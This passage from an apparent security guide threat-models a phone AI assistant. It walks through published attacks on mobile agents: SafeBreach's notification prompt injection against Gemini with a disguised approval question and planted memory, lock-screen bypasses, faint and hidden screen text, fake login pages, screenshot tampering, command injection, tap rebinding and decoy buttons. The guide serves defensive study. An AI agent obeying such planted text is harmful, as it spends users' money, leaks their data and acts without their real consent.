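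The team should also ask whether it could respond to an attack. It can't repair Android's lock screen, but it can decide what the assistant does while the phone is locked, which is enough to keep the position in scope.

On this basis, the running example covers the first six rows of the table, the assistant's own errors, and mistakes and data leaks at the model's provider. It excludes a provider that deliberately sabotages its customers, although the checks on physical commands would limit the damage from that too. It also excludes a malicious user where only that user's own money and messages are at stake, but the household's safety goals still apply to that user's commands.

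A threat model should state why it excludes each attacker and what change would require reconsidering that exclusion. For example, "nobody can tamper with a controlling computer, because there isn't one" stops being true if a later version moves the assistant's code to a laptop.

### Are malicious apps realistic?

Researchers disagree about whether attacks that begin with a malicious app are realistic enough to deserve much attention. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hijacking JARVIS*, argue that they usually aren't. Many attacks on web agents use pop-ups or invisible page elements, but on Android usually only an app's developer has the permissions to produce their equivalents. They say an app built for this purpose would struggle to pass a security review and an agent would rarely encounter it in normal use.

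Sellers, advertisers and people who post on social media need no such access, because they publish text through legitimate channels and the agent has to read it to do its task. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the operating system, the apps and the agent are sound, and that the attacker controls only third-party content. Hand-written content of this kind misled the agents they tested in 28.8% of cases on average. That figure supports their claim that ordinary content is dangerous, but it doesn't measure how rare malicious apps are. They support that claim by reasoning about permissions and app review.

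One reason to test installed apps is that a malicious app may need very little access to attack an agent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) assumes an app that looks harmless and requests none of Android's dangerous permissions, so a reviewer looking for suspicious permission requests would find none. The app can draw anything in its own window and bring other apps to the front by normal means. Its developer can rehearse on a similar phone to learn where buttons sit and how long the agent takes to respond.

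The possible gain is also large. The attacker in *Mind the Gap* wants to operate a banking or messaging app that the sandbox would otherwise keep out of reach. Zhang and colleagues consider apps ranging from those with no permissions to those with accessibility or storage access, which users commonly grant to utility apps.

Criminals have also put hostile apps on phones before. In the Black Hat Asia 2026 talk *VsyncBreaker*, Cheng cites banking malware such as Anubis as a reason to study tapjacking, in which one app covers another to trick the user into tapping something. This malware deceived people, so it doesn't show that attackers are now targeting agents, but it does make it harder to rely on app review alone to rule out a hostile app on the phone.

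*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between the two. It judges each route into the agent separately, by whether the route stays within the privileges of an ordinary third party, whether the text stays visible long enough for a screenshot to catch it, and how much the route can convey.

| Route | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text in mail, messages or posts | Keep | Needs no privilege, persists and can hold long instructions |
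| Fake dialog inside a repackaged app | Keep | The app draws in its own window, so it needs no extra permission |
| Window drawn over another app | Exclude | Needs a permission that Android doesn't grant by default |
| System notification | Exclude | The banner is short-lived and has little room |
| False app name or icon | Exclude | Affects only which app the agent opens |

A repackaged app is an altered copy of someone else's app. Jin and colleagues agree with Liu and colleagues that overlay attacks require a lot from the attacker, but don't conclude that every hostile app is unrealistic.

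The remaining dispute is over how many phones that run an agent also carry a hostile app, and neither side bases its argument on a count. Uncertainty about frequency belongs in the threat model's risk rating and is a weak reason to drop an attacker position from the list. The running example keeps both positions and starts with remote senders, because they don't have to persuade anyone to install anything.

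The exclusion of notifications also doesn't apply to the running example. A banner may disappear before an agent takes its next screenshot, but the assistant has notification access and receives the text directly. The team therefore has to assess each route based on the inputs its own agent receives.

### What a message reaches before anyone reads it

A remote sender's text or attachment can reach several programs before the user opens the message. LWN's *A 0-click exploit chain for the Pixel 9 (Project Zero)* summarises an example from Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Google Messages automatically decodes audio attachments to transcribe them, which exposes the decoding software to zero-click attacks, those that need no action by the victim. Project Zero published a working exploit chain of this type for the Pixel 9.

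That attack targets faults in conventional software, so a team that looked only for malicious instructions would miss it. An AI feature still creates the exposure, because the phone decodes the recording early to make it easier to search and understand. Google's scam filter adds another model that reads strangers' messages, to protect the user. For both features, a diagram needs a data flow from the sender that doesn't pass through the user.

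In the running example too, a stranger's words may reach the cloud model before the user sees them. The sender still needs the assistant to act on those words, and the usual obstacle is that the user must confirm the action first.

### The notification attack on Gemini

In *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), published on 3 June, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach describes a way he found to get that confirmation without the user understanding what they had approved. The attack worked on Gemini's voice assistant for Android and began with an ordinary message through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or any other app that posts notifications. It needed no malicious app on the phone (The Hacker News, 2026).

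The same team had earlier used calendar invitations to control devices in a home. That attack relied on delayed tool invocation, a technique Johann Rehberger first published, in which an attacker uses hidden text to instruct the assistant to wait until the user next says something like "thanks" and then act. Google then blocked the technique, and when Yair tried it again, Gemini refused every time.

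However, he noticed that Gemini would open a window if it had just asked whether to and the user had answered "yes". He inferred that a security check compared the user's last words with Gemini's last output. His report includes no confirmation of this from Google, but the explanation fits what he observed. The attack used this behaviour as follows.

1. The attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the phone posts a notification.
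2. The user asks Gemini to read out the new notifications. A tool fetches them, and the attacker's text enters the conversation.
3. Following that text, Gemini produces two questions. One asks permission for the attacker's action, in a form the user won't take in. The other is harmless and easy to understand.
4. The voice assistant opens the microphone for a reply, and the user says "yes" to the harmless question.
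5. The check finds a request for permission followed by a "yes", and lets the tool run.

Yair hid the first question by putting it in a language the user didn't speak, so that it sounded like a glitch. In another version, he put it in the text of a link, which Gemini displayed but didn't read aloud, so a driver listening to the assistant would hear only the harmless question. Yair then combined the two methods, so that even someone who glanced at the screen might not understand the link.

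SafeBreach calls this method fake context alignment. The user and the security check each see a sensible conversation, but they see different ones.

#### What the attack achieved

With this approval, Yair got Gemini to control connected devices in a home. He also got it to store a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages. The earlier calendar attack had achieved neither of these lasting changes. SafeBreach warns that a false entry could affect the assistant on the user's other devices, because Gemini's memory belongs to the user's Google account.

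Another demonstration made the phone join a Zoom meeting and transmit video. Gemini refused web addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service didn't rate as safe, but it followed a redirect from an acceptable address to one that opened Zoom. An attacker would need two positions from the table: someone who can send a message and the owner of a website. For the demonstration, Yair changed the test phone's settings so that SafeBreach's own domain pointed to a local server. The company's real website never contained the redirect.

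Some of the harm required no tool. The hidden text could make Gemini read out a false message and attribute it to a real contact. Gemini took the contact's name from the other notifications, so the attacker didn't need to know it. A driver who hears their own assistant attribute a message to their manager has little reason to doubt it and no easy way to check it.

SafeBreach demonstrates these results in videos and doesn't publish a success rate, so the evidence shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers found no evidence of anyone using the attack in the wild.

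#### What Google changed

SafeBreach reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a program that tries to recognise malicious text, had stopped the injections and the delayed actions described in the report. According to Jungco, Google made the change on its servers, so users didn't have to install an update. The Hacker News says SafeBreach lists no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A team that watched only that catalogue could have missed the attack.

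The classifier acts on the attacker's text. The approval went wrong in the way Gemini matches a "yes" with a question, and the public account doesn't describe any change to that step. If Google left it unchanged, a new wording that gets past the classifier might exploit it again. SafeBreach argues that existing defences will remain inadequate while one model receives both the system's instructions and outside content.

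The fix doesn't protect the running example, because its team handles approvals with its own code. There, the attack would start with a notification that passes through Android to the assistant (3, 2) and then to the model cloud (6). The misleading question would reach the user, the user's answer would come back (1), and a command to open the window would go to the home platform and the device (8, 9). If the user is driving and nobody else is home, the open window breaches the second safety goal.

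A log that recorded only "user approved" would make this worse. An investigator would find a real answer in the user's voice and might conclude that the user had asked for the window to open. The team needs to record the exact question, how the assistant presented it and what text the model had read beforehand. Under STRIDE, the incident is an elevation of privilege for the sender and leaves a repudiation problem for the user.

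### The person holding the phone

A phone's lock screen used to offer little beyond the camera, emergency calls and notifications. An assistant adds more actions, some of them by design. Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* explains how to let Gemini make calls and send texts without unlocking the phone. A user who allows texting from the lock screen also allows it for anyone who picks up the phone. An older version of the page says that requests involving personal content, such as reading the calendar, require the user to unlock the phone first.

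In 2026, a flaw in Android 16 let people holding someone else's locked phone send texts through Gemini, even if the owner had withdrawn Gemini's access to Messages. *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone* (Cluley, 2026) summarises reports that the technology news site The Register had received since May. Asking Gemini to send a text from the lock screen brought up a PIN prompt, but pressing two on-screen buttons at the same moment bypassed the prompt and sent the text.

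The attacker could then reconnect other apps, including WhatsApp, by naming them in Gemini's text box. These connections remained after the owner unlocked the phone, so the attacker could return it within minutes and leave the assistant with access that the owner had deliberately removed. Unlike a notification attack, this one requires physical access to the phone and reaches only one victim at a time, but it doesn't depend on the model misinterpreting its input.

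Similar faults had occurred before. Payatu's *Android Lock Screen Bypass Through Google Gemini* describes one on Android 14 caused by a race condition, where the result depends on the timing of two events. On Samsung phones, the events involved the Bixby assistant and a keyboard control. On other phones, activating Gemini could trigger the fault directly. The fault exposed Google accounts, Gemini data and connected apps without a PIN.

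It is unclear whether the 2026 flaw has been fixed on users' phones. ETV Bharat's *Android Bug Allowed Gemini To Let Anyone Send Messages From Your Locked Phone* (2026), published on 20 July, quotes Google as saying that it had implemented a fix and would fully deploy it that week. Google said the flaw wasn't specific to Pixel phones but didn't name the affected models. ETV Bharat's Hindi edition noted the same day that nobody had independently confirmed the fix on phones. On 23 July, Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* (2026) still described the fix as on its way. Later news coverage doesn't appear to include independent confirmation either.

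Cluley mentions a researcher who, in May, bypassed the lock on a fully updated Pixel 6a through Gemini's Deep Research feature, and Privacy Guides treats that as a separate bypass. The reports from July don't make clear whether Google's fix closes both routes. Until a team has tested its supported phones, it should assume that someone holding a locked one may be able to use Gemini.

The team can give its own assistant a shorter list of tools while the phone is locked. Switching on a hall light could stay on the list. Opening windows, sending messages and reconnecting an app should wait until Android reports that the user has unlocked the phone. The assistant should check this again just before it acts, because a timing fault could make an earlier check worthless.

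## Attackers with an app on the same phone

Android's sandbox stops a malicious torch app from accessing a banking app, but a phone agent may look at the torch app's window shortly before acting in the banking app. What the agent sees in that window can then influence what it does in the banking app. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them.

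Android's usual checks establish which app is making a request, but not where the request's content came from, so they miss this attack. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a message that an agent copies from an advert. The message reaches the receiving app under the same identity as one the user supplied, even if the agent sends it through AppFunctions instead of tapping.

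### Seven attacks on five agents

Zhang and colleagues wrote a single Android app that carries out seven attacks and tested it against five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. All five run on a computer and control the phone over the debugging link. They used two unrooted phones, running Android 14 and 15, and a Windows laptop, and ran each attack 20 times per agent. Each agent was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks.

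| Attack | Permission the app needs | Agents affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text over the screen | Overlay | All five | Models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials |
| Text in hidden parts of the display | Overlay | All five | Every agent read it |
| Fake login page | Accessibility | All five | 20 of 20 |
| Altered screenshot | Shared storage | All but MobA | 19 or 20 of 20 |
| Typed text intercepted in a broadcast | None | Open-AutoGLM, Mobile-Agent-v3, MobA | 20 of 20 |
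| Typed text read through accessibility | Accessibility | All five | 20 of 20 |
| Commands run on the computer | Depends on how the text gets in | All but Open-AutoGLM | 20 of 20 |

These results measure different kinds of success. For faint text, hidden text and altered screenshots, a trial succeeded if the model read what the attacker had planted, whether or not the agent would have obeyed it. In the other four attacks, the attacker obtained the typed data or ran a program.

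#### What the screenshot contains

The faint text sits in a transparent window over the whole screen. At 2 to 5% opacity, people can't normally see it, but it changes the pixel values in the screenshot. Zhang and colleagues tested six models at opacities from 2 to 20%, and the lowest score was AutoGLM-Phone's 18 out of 20 at 2%.

Text can also hide where the display has no visible pixels. Phones have rounded corners and a hole or notch for the camera, but a screenshot is a full rectangle. For a corner of radius *R*, the width *w* hidden at a distance *y* below the top edge is

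*w* = *R* − √(*R*² − (*R* − *y*)²)

On a Pixel 4, where *R* is 132 pixels, the rounded corner hides just under 80 pixels of the row 12 pixels from the top, which is enough for a short command. Any app can get the corner radius from Android because legitimate apps need it for layout. An agent's developer can use the same formula to black out the corners before the screenshot goes to the model. Zhang and colleagues call this a workaround, since the fault lies in the hardware, but it should do little harm because the user can't see anything there either.

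The malicious app's accessibility service detects when WeChat opens and covers it with a fully visible copy of the login page within 50 milliseconds. The agents typed the user's credentials into the copy in all 100 trials, which shows that they couldn't tell it from the original. The task was to log in to WeChat, so the agents needed to find a login page. The trials didn't test how they would react to one that made no sense for the task.

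#### Channels that were meant for testing

Four of the agents save each screenshot as a file in the phone's shared storage and then copy it to the computer. Over 100 trials per agent, Zhang and colleagues measured gaps of 50 to 500 milliseconds between the two steps, with an average of about 210. Mobile-Agent-v3 has the longest gap because its code pauses for half a second. The malicious app checks the folder every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so it has time to alter the image before the computer copies it.

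The researchers also hid material in an image's colour information without changing its brightness, because human eyes are much less sensitive to small differences in colour. They suggest that a stranger could send such an image through a messaging app, without needing a malicious app on the phone. They didn't measure how well this would work.

Three agents type some or all of their text by broadcast, a kind of Android message that any app can register to receive. Open-AutoGLM sends everything it types this way, to a keyboard made for automated testing. Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA use broadcasts only when the text contains characters outside the basic English set. The trials used a calendar entry with such characters in a person's name, so they always triggered the leak. An entry without those characters would have leaked only from Open-AutoGLM.

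An accessibility service can read typed text however the agent enters it, because Android notifies the service whenever the contents of a text field change. According to Zhang and colleagues, the service can also read the contents of password fields this way.

The remaining attack depends on how an agent turns the model's answer into a command. Four of the five agents run a command on the computer that includes the text they are about to type. If that text contains certain punctuation marks, the computer treats what follows them as a new command. In the trials, the planted text opened the Windows calculator.

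#### From the phone to the computer

Zhang and colleagues combined three of these attacks against AppAgent. The user had asked the agent to open WeChat and send Alice a message.

1. The app displays faint text that imitates a system notice and asks for a short wait before the next screenshot. The agent waits, which lengthens the gap from a fraction of a second to several seconds.
2. The app alters the next screenshot, adding an instruction to type a particular string.
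3. The model returns the string as text for the message. AppAgent pastes it into a command line, and the computer runs part of it.

The test command only wrote a folder's name to a file, but a real attacker could have sent one that downloaded and ran other software. A sandboxed phone app with only overlay and storage permissions could therefore run programs on the user's computer. The researchers don't give a success rate for the complete chain. The separate trials didn't test whether an agent would obey faint text, but one did so at least once in the complete chain.

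### The assumptions behind the attacks, and the fixes

The numbers in the next table refer to the crossings in the running example's diagram. If the agent runs on a computer, crossing 2 is the debugging link.

| Attack | Crossings | False assumption | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text | 3, 2 | The user can see everything the agent can | Increase the screenshot's contrast |
| Hidden areas | 3, 2 | A screenshot shows only what the display shows | Mask those areas |
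| Fake login page | 3, 2 | The page in front belongs to the app the agent opened | Check which app is in front before and after each action |
| Altered screenshot | 2 | Nothing can change the file before the computer collects it | Stream the image without saving a file |
| Intercepted broadcast | 2, 3 | Only the keyboard receives the text | Restrict who can receive the broadcast |
| Accessibility reading | 2, 3 | Only the app with the text field sees the text | None that fits |
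| Commands on the computer | 6, then the computer | The model's answer can only be text to type | Pass the text as data, separate from the command |

Zhang and colleagues tested none of these fixes, but there is indirect evidence for two of them. MobA already streams its screenshots, and the screenshot attack failed against it. Open-AutoGLM encodes its text before passing it on, and the command attack failed against it. The Hacker News points out that neither project uses both fixes.

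The contrast fix is the least convincing. Stronger contrast might wash out the faint text, but it might also make it easier for the model to read. A separate program that compared the two versions and stopped the task when new words appeared would be more useful, though nobody seems to have tried this.

The paper recommends protecting shared memory and deleting temporary files to counter accessibility reading, but the attack uses neither. Android's Advanced Protection setting would help more because it withdraws accessibility access from ordinary apps, though it would also disable the assistant in the running example.

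As a defence, Open-AutoGLM asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, but its model decides which actions are sensitive from the screenshot the attacker has altered. Zhang and colleagues recommend basing that decision on what the action does. The assistant's team could do this by having ordinary code ask for confirmation before every payment, whatever the model has concluded about the page. Confirmation can't stop either method of intercepting typed text, because the attacker only reads the text and doesn't change what the assistant does.

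The Hacker News inspected the projects' code on 17 July 2026 and found the vulnerable screenshot, command and broadcast code still in place. Zhang told the site that the maintainers hadn't replied and that his team had no evidence that the attacks had been used outside a controlled setting. The attacks work only when the malicious app is on the phone, debugging is switched on and the agent is in the middle of a task. Anyone who follows Open-AutoGLM's installation guide will have debugging switched on.

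#### Which agents escape

First-party agents should avoid most of the channel attacks because the system permissions that *ActReal* describes let them work without a debugging link or a controlling computer. A model that reads screenshots could still pick up faint text, and an accessibility service might still read what the agent types into an ordinary text field. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any first-party agents and note that commercial products may have unpublished defences.

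Only some of these attacks apply to the running example. Its assistant has no controlling computer and types through the accessibility service, so attacks using altered screenshot files, broadcasts or command lines don't apply. Faint text, hidden areas, fake pages and accessibility reading still count as threats, at least until the team has tested them on its own phones.

### The delay between looking and acting

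An agent's tap can land in the wrong app even if the screen it read was accurate and it chose the right button. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates this with an attack called action rebinding. A user asks the agent to write a note in a notes app, without knowing that the app is malicious. The agent takes a screenshot, and the model chooses the button for a new note. While the model is working, the notes app brings a shopping app to the front whose purchase button is in the same place. The agent then taps those coordinates and buys something.

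Android delivers a tap to whatever is at that point on the screen when the tap arrives. For the attack to work, the switch (at time *T*ₛ) must happen after the agent takes its screenshot (*T*ₒ) and before it taps (*T*ₐ). The timeline below uses average times measured for AutoGLM, the fastest agent in the study, and an example time for the switch.

```
seconds   0.0           0.4            1.5             4.6
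           |-------------|--------------|---------------|
agent     opens notes   takes          model is        taps the old
          app           screenshot     still working   position
screen    notes app     notes app      SHOPPING APP    SHOPPING APP
```

Across five agents, the average gap between screenshot and tap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. The gap was stable enough for an attacker to set a fixed delay in advance, and switching apps takes a small fraction of that time.

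The model reasons between the screenshot and the tap, so each extra second of reasoning adds a second to the gap. *Mind the Gap* says that safety measures that make an agent reason for longer give the attacker more time, but it doesn't measure that effect separately. Redirecting a single tap already worked every time on all the agents tested, so a longer gap would mainly give the attacker more room for error.

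#### What the redirected taps could do

The study covered six agents: Mobile-Agent-v3, Droidrun, mobile-use, AppAgent, mobiagent and AutoGLM. Its 15 tasks included sending a text message, installing an app, starting a VPN, deleting files and buying something online. An attacker could make Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun do all 15. AppAgent did the fewest, with 10, because it failed at several tasks that needed more than one redirected tap.

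Longer attacks exploit the agent's tendency to recover from mistakes. When the agent ends up in the wrong app, it usually tries to return to the one the user asked for. That app belongs to the attacker, who can then prepare another button and redirect another tap. Three of the five agents in this part of the study always returned. Mobile-use and AutoGLM returned 45.7% of the time because they preferred the back button, which didn't always lead to the attacker's app. The attacker could raise that rate by posting a notification over the back button.

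Confirmation dialogs stopped most attacks when the malicious app gave no reason for its request. The agents accepted only 1 of 60 requests to delete files, but 34 of 60 when the app first displayed a message about clearing storage space. With the message, acceptance ranged from 3 out of 10 for Mobile-Agent-v3 and AppAgent to 10 out of 10 for AutoGLM. The paper's introduction reports a rise from 0% to 100%, which is true only of AutoGLM.

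Permissions are also a weaker barrier than Zhang and colleagues' list suggests. *Mind the Gap* found that if the malicious app merely opened Android's accessibility settings, the agents often completed the remaining steps to grant it access. An app that began without any dangerous permission could then read typed text or show a fake login page.

In the running example, this attack creates another way to open the windows. The assistant normally controls them through its own tool, where the team can check each command. If the home platform's app is also on the phone, a malicious app could bring it to the front just before the assistant taps "add to basket", and the tap could land on "open windows". The command would then go from the home platform's app to the platform without using crossing 8, bypassing the assistant's checks. The team therefore needs to know which other apps on the phone can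 move something, including those the assistant never opens on purpose.

#### Checking again before the tap

*Mind the Gap* proposes no defence. Running the foreground check that Zhang and colleagues suggest immediately before the tap would catch the attack, because the wrong app would be in front. Running it only after the tap would be too late to prevent a purchase. *Mind the Gap* found that an agent restricted to certain apps goes straight back to the permitted app when another appears, which makes the attack easier to repeat. If the check finds the wrong app in front, the assistant should therefore stop and tell the user instead of trying again.

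The closest tested defence was built for desktop computers. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds between the agent's screenshot and its click over ten tasks. Xu then built a program that takes another screenshot just before each click. It cancels the click if the 160 by 160 pixel square around the target has changed noticeably, if more than 0.2% of the rest of the screen has changed, or if a suspicious new window has opened.

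With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent's model, the program stopped all 180 trials of two attacks that changed the visible screen. It added less than a tenth of a second per action and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. It was almost useless against a third attack, which put a transparent layer over a web page after the first screenshot. Comparing images couldn't reveal this attack because nothing visible changed.

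A phone version would need new limits, because an animated advert can easily change more than 0.2% of the screen without any attack, and an assistant that keeps cancelling its own taps would complete few tasks. The assistant could compare the area around the button and also check the name of the app in front, which Android supplies as text.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) tested a similar check for agents that work in web browsers. The check watches the page's structure and layout, and it blocked every manipulation in the evaluation. However, the check and the action are still separate steps, so a change could still happen between them, though only within a fraction of a second instead of seconds. To prevent this, Android would have to deliver a tap only to the app the agent meant it for, which an operating system redesigned for agents could do.

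First-party agents have the same delay. *Mind the Gap* argues that every method of capturing the screen and injecting taps leaves this delay, because the model needs time to answer. Its experiments covered only open-source agents, but the argument seems sound. The strict mode of Android's Computer Control may limit the damage, but a switch between two approved apps could still redirect a tap.

### Apps made to look different to agents

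In both previous studies, the attacker had to act at the right moment or draw over another app. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, built the deception into the app before its release. The app needs no overlay permission, and the attack doesn't depend on detecting an agent or knowing the user's request in advance.

The researchers added a harmless decoy button to each of 13 open-source apps, along with text that encouraged agents to press it. For agents that read screenshots, they placed the decoy around the camera hole and wrote the text in nearly the same colour as the background. For agents that read the list of interface elements, they added tiny buttons with misleading descriptions and attached false warnings to some of the real buttons. A program tried different wordings on sample tasks and kept those that worked best.

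They then tested five agent frameworks with three models on 546 tasks, keeping the test instructions separate from those used to tune the text. An app counted as misleading an agent on a task if the agent chose the decoy in at least two of three runs.

| Test | What counted as success | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altered screenshots or element lists given directly to the agent | Choosing the decoy as the first action | 77.4% |
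| Altered apps running on phones or emulators | Pressing the decoy within five steps | 67.2% |

Zhang and colleagues mostly tested whether models could read hidden text, whereas these figures measure how often agents acted on it. The agents only pressed a harmless button, though, which doesn't show that they would send money. Some of the tasks were impossible in the app, such as sending a text message from a notes app, but the rate was similar for tasks the app could do.

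Used alone, false claims about the state of the app worked best. A notice that the user must verify an account first, for example, misled agents more often than an offer of a quicker route or a recommendation. None of the 195 participants (186 who looked at screenshots and 9 who used an altered app) noticed the text unprompted. Even after being told where to look, 37.1% of the screenshot group couldn't find it. Having the user watch the assistant is therefore a poor safeguard against this attack.

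Li and colleagues also varied how much reasoning one model did before acting. On tasks the app supported, the attack's success rate in running apps rose from 43.3% with minimal reasoning to 79.1% with high reasoning. They suggest that the model may keep returning to the planted text and treating it as evidence. They tested only one model in one agent, so the size of the effect may differ in others. Longer reasoning also delays the tap, but even without that delay, the result gives teams reason to test longer reasoning before relying on it as a defence.

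The attack uses crossings 3 and 2, and it exploits the assumption that an app shows the agent and the user the same interface. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, warning the model about such tricks, training models to resist them, or blurring and compressing screenshots so that faint text disappears. In their logs, a small model often ignored the faint text, possibly because it received a coarser image. Blurring is nearly the opposite of the contrast increase that Zhang and colleagues propose, and it could also remove small print the agent needs, such as a delivery charge.

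### Keeping track of where content came from

Ahn and Lee modified Android to record which app supplied each item the agent read through the accessibility service. Before the agent could send a message, the system checked the record and withheld the message if the agent had recently read anything from an untrusted app. This defence doesn't depend on recognising deceptive text.

This blocked every attack selected for the test. It also withheld harmless messages after the agent had read untrusted content, and an old record could affect a later, unrelated task. The typical request in the running example requires the assistant to read the washing powder's delivery date in the shopping app and then send it to Sam. If the shopping app counts as untrusted, that message would also be withheld.

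The app's name is also too coarse a label, because many apps display web pages inside their own windows, and one page may contain an advert from another company. Ahn and Lee found that the accessibility data they inspected identified the app but not which web document an item came from. With a modified browser that supplied this information, the agent chose no forbidden item in 24 trials. However, the prototype simulated the user's approval and did not protect the browser's records against forgery.

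Ahn and Lee also say that an action should meet two separate conditions. Its content must come from an acceptable source, and the user must have authorised the action itself, including the recipient. The assistant's team can't add source labels to Android, but it can enforce the second condition in its own code by checking, before the message goes out, that Sam is the person the user named.

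## Tracing what private data the agent sees and where it goes

Even when the assistant messages the right Sam, it may tell Sam too much, and it may have sent far more to the model's provider. To check, the team draws up a data inventory that records, for each kind of private data the agent can reach, which tool reads it, how much of it the task needs, which trust zones it enters and how long it stays there.

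The table traces what private data the agent sees and where it goes for the request "Order more washing powder, tell Sam when it will arrive, and have the house warm by six." The accessibility tree is the structured list of on-screen elements that Android's accessibility service supplies. "Cloud" means the model's provider. The storage periods are illustrative.

| Data | Tool that reads it | What the request needs | Zones it enters | How long it stays |
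|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen images | Accessibility service | Product, price, delivery date, buttons to press | Android, assistant, cloud | One step on the phone, 30 days in the cloud |
| Accessibility tree | Accessibility service | The same items, as text | Android, assistant, cloud | One step on the phone, 30 days in the cloud |
| Notifications | Notification access | Nothing | Android, assistant, cloud | One task on the phone, 30 days in the cloud |
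| Messages | Mail tool, screen | Only the new message to Sam | Assistant, cloud, messaging app, Sam's phone | 30 days in the cloud, as long as Sam likes on Sam's phone |
| Contacts | Screen | Sam's entry | Android, assistant, cloud | 30 days in the cloud |
| Location | No tool of its own, but addresses appear on the screen and in the calendar | The delivery address, which the shop already has | Android, assistant, cloud | 30 days in the cloud |
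| Files | Mail tool, through attachments | Nothing | Mail service, assistant, cloud | One task on the phone, 30 days in the cloud |
| Sensor data | Home tools | Room temperature, state of the boiler | Devices, home platform, assistant, cloud | 30 days in the cloud, longer in the platform's history |
| Stored memory | The assistant's own memory | The usual brand of washing powder | Assistant, cloud | Until the user deletes it, with a new copy in the cloud at each request |

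The request needs nothing from notifications or attachments, so the assistant has no reason to read either. The team should also look for the longest period in the last column. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) notes that model services may keep screenshots in their abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days by default, and may keep some stored conversations for longer. Deleting an image from the phone after two seconds does not delete the service's copy.

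The assistant's log needs its own row. A fuller log helps an investigator more, but logging everything the model reads creates a second copy of the user's private data. A reasonable compromise is to keep the log on the phone and store the full text only for tasks that sent a message, spent money or moved something.

### People who never agreed

Sam didn't choose to install the user's assistant, but when it opens the messaging app, the cloud receives Sam's name, photo and latest message, along with those of everyone else near the top of the chat list. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a 2026 research review, notes that agents can also combine traces from messages, mail, calendars and documents to infer sensitive things about people close to the user. For example, a clinic's address in the calendar and a worried message from the user's sister might together reveal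 an illness that neither mentions. The review also points out that information that is acceptable in one person's dealings with an assistant can be improper in someone else's.

The home tools raise the same problem for everyone in the house. To enforce the safety goal for the ground-floor windows, some part of the system has to check whether anyone is home and awake, but the model doesn't need that information. Ordinary code on the phone can read the sensors and allow or block a request to open a window, without sending the household's movements to the cloud.

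The inventory should therefore have another column for whom each kind of data is about. If that includes people other than the user, the user's permission alone isn't enough, and the team has more reason to keep the data on the phone or not let the agent read it at all.

### Booking a table in two ways

Suppose the user asks the assistant to book a table for four at a particular restaurant at seven on Friday. The assistant could tap through a booking app and send a screenshot to the cloud at each step. If Android allowed it, the assistant could instead call one function that the app's developer had declared.

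The model needs five pieces of information for the booking: the restaurant, the date, the time, the number of guests and whether the booking succeeded. The app already holds the user's name and phone number and can send them to the restaurant without the model. The figures below are illustrative and count each piece of information once, even if it appears in several screenshots.

| Route | Fields sent to the cloud | Fields needed | Excess | Excess as a share of fields sent |
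|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 16 | 5 | 11 | 69% |
| Function that returns the whole booking record | 7 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Function that returns only success or failure | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

In this example, the screenshots also show the user's name, phone number, email address, date of birth, nut allergy, current location, two earlier bookings and the last four digits of a payment card. A banner from the messaging app adds a friend's name and the start of a message. The function that returns the whole record unnecessarily sends the name and phone number to the model, so replacing taps with functions helps only to the extent that the developer limits what the function returns.

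A plain count treats a nut allergy and an email address as equally private. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAPED*, a system that masks screenshots before they leave the phone, use weights instead. Identity details and preferences count 1, private messages 2, and health, financial and legal facts 3. Their leakage rate is

leakage = (weights of the excess items that someone could infer) ÷ (weights of all the excess items)

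With these weights, the 11 excess fields in the booking total 16. The allergy and the card digits count 3 each, the message counts 2, and the other eight fields count 1 each. If a mask hid all of these fields except the allergy and the card digits, 2 of the 11 (18%) would still be visible, but the weighted leakage would be 6/16, or 38%.

### What screenshots give away, and what masking can save

Cen and colleagues tested how much a provider could learn from such images if it followed the rules but studied what it received. They invented 50 people and recorded 320 phone tasks in 16 apps, averaging 11.4 screenshots per task. Each recording contained seven to ten private details. They then asked five models to list the details on each screenshot and build a profile of the person.

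GPT-5-mini did best, getting about 70% of the profile right. It got 83% of the details stated on the screen and 59% of those it had to infer. The paper gives its success rate at spotting individual details as 74.7% in one place and 82.5% in another. The researchers had planted the details, about a third of them with an image generator, but the model did about as well on unaltered screenshots that happened to contain private information. Repeating the exercise five times on the same images, with the earlier answers still in the conversation, raised its profile score by 8.2 percentage points.

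People are poor judges of what models can infer about them from recordings. Cen and colleagues showed recordings to 16 volunteers and asked them to rate the risk to personal attributes. When a volunteer rated the risk to an attribute as low or uncertain, the models had correctly inferred that attribute in 32% of cases. A consent screen that asks users whether they mind sharing a screenshot relies on this same judgement.

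Removing names and numbers from screenshots barely reduces leakage. Shen and colleagues planted private facts in 28 tasks and counted only successful runs, so that a masking method couldn't score well by making the task fail. Weighted leakage was 0.766 with raw screenshots and 0.752 after text replacement. Most of the remaining leakage came from pictures and context. For example, when an agent shopped for sunglasses, the shop's recommendations for baby products suggested a pregnancy.

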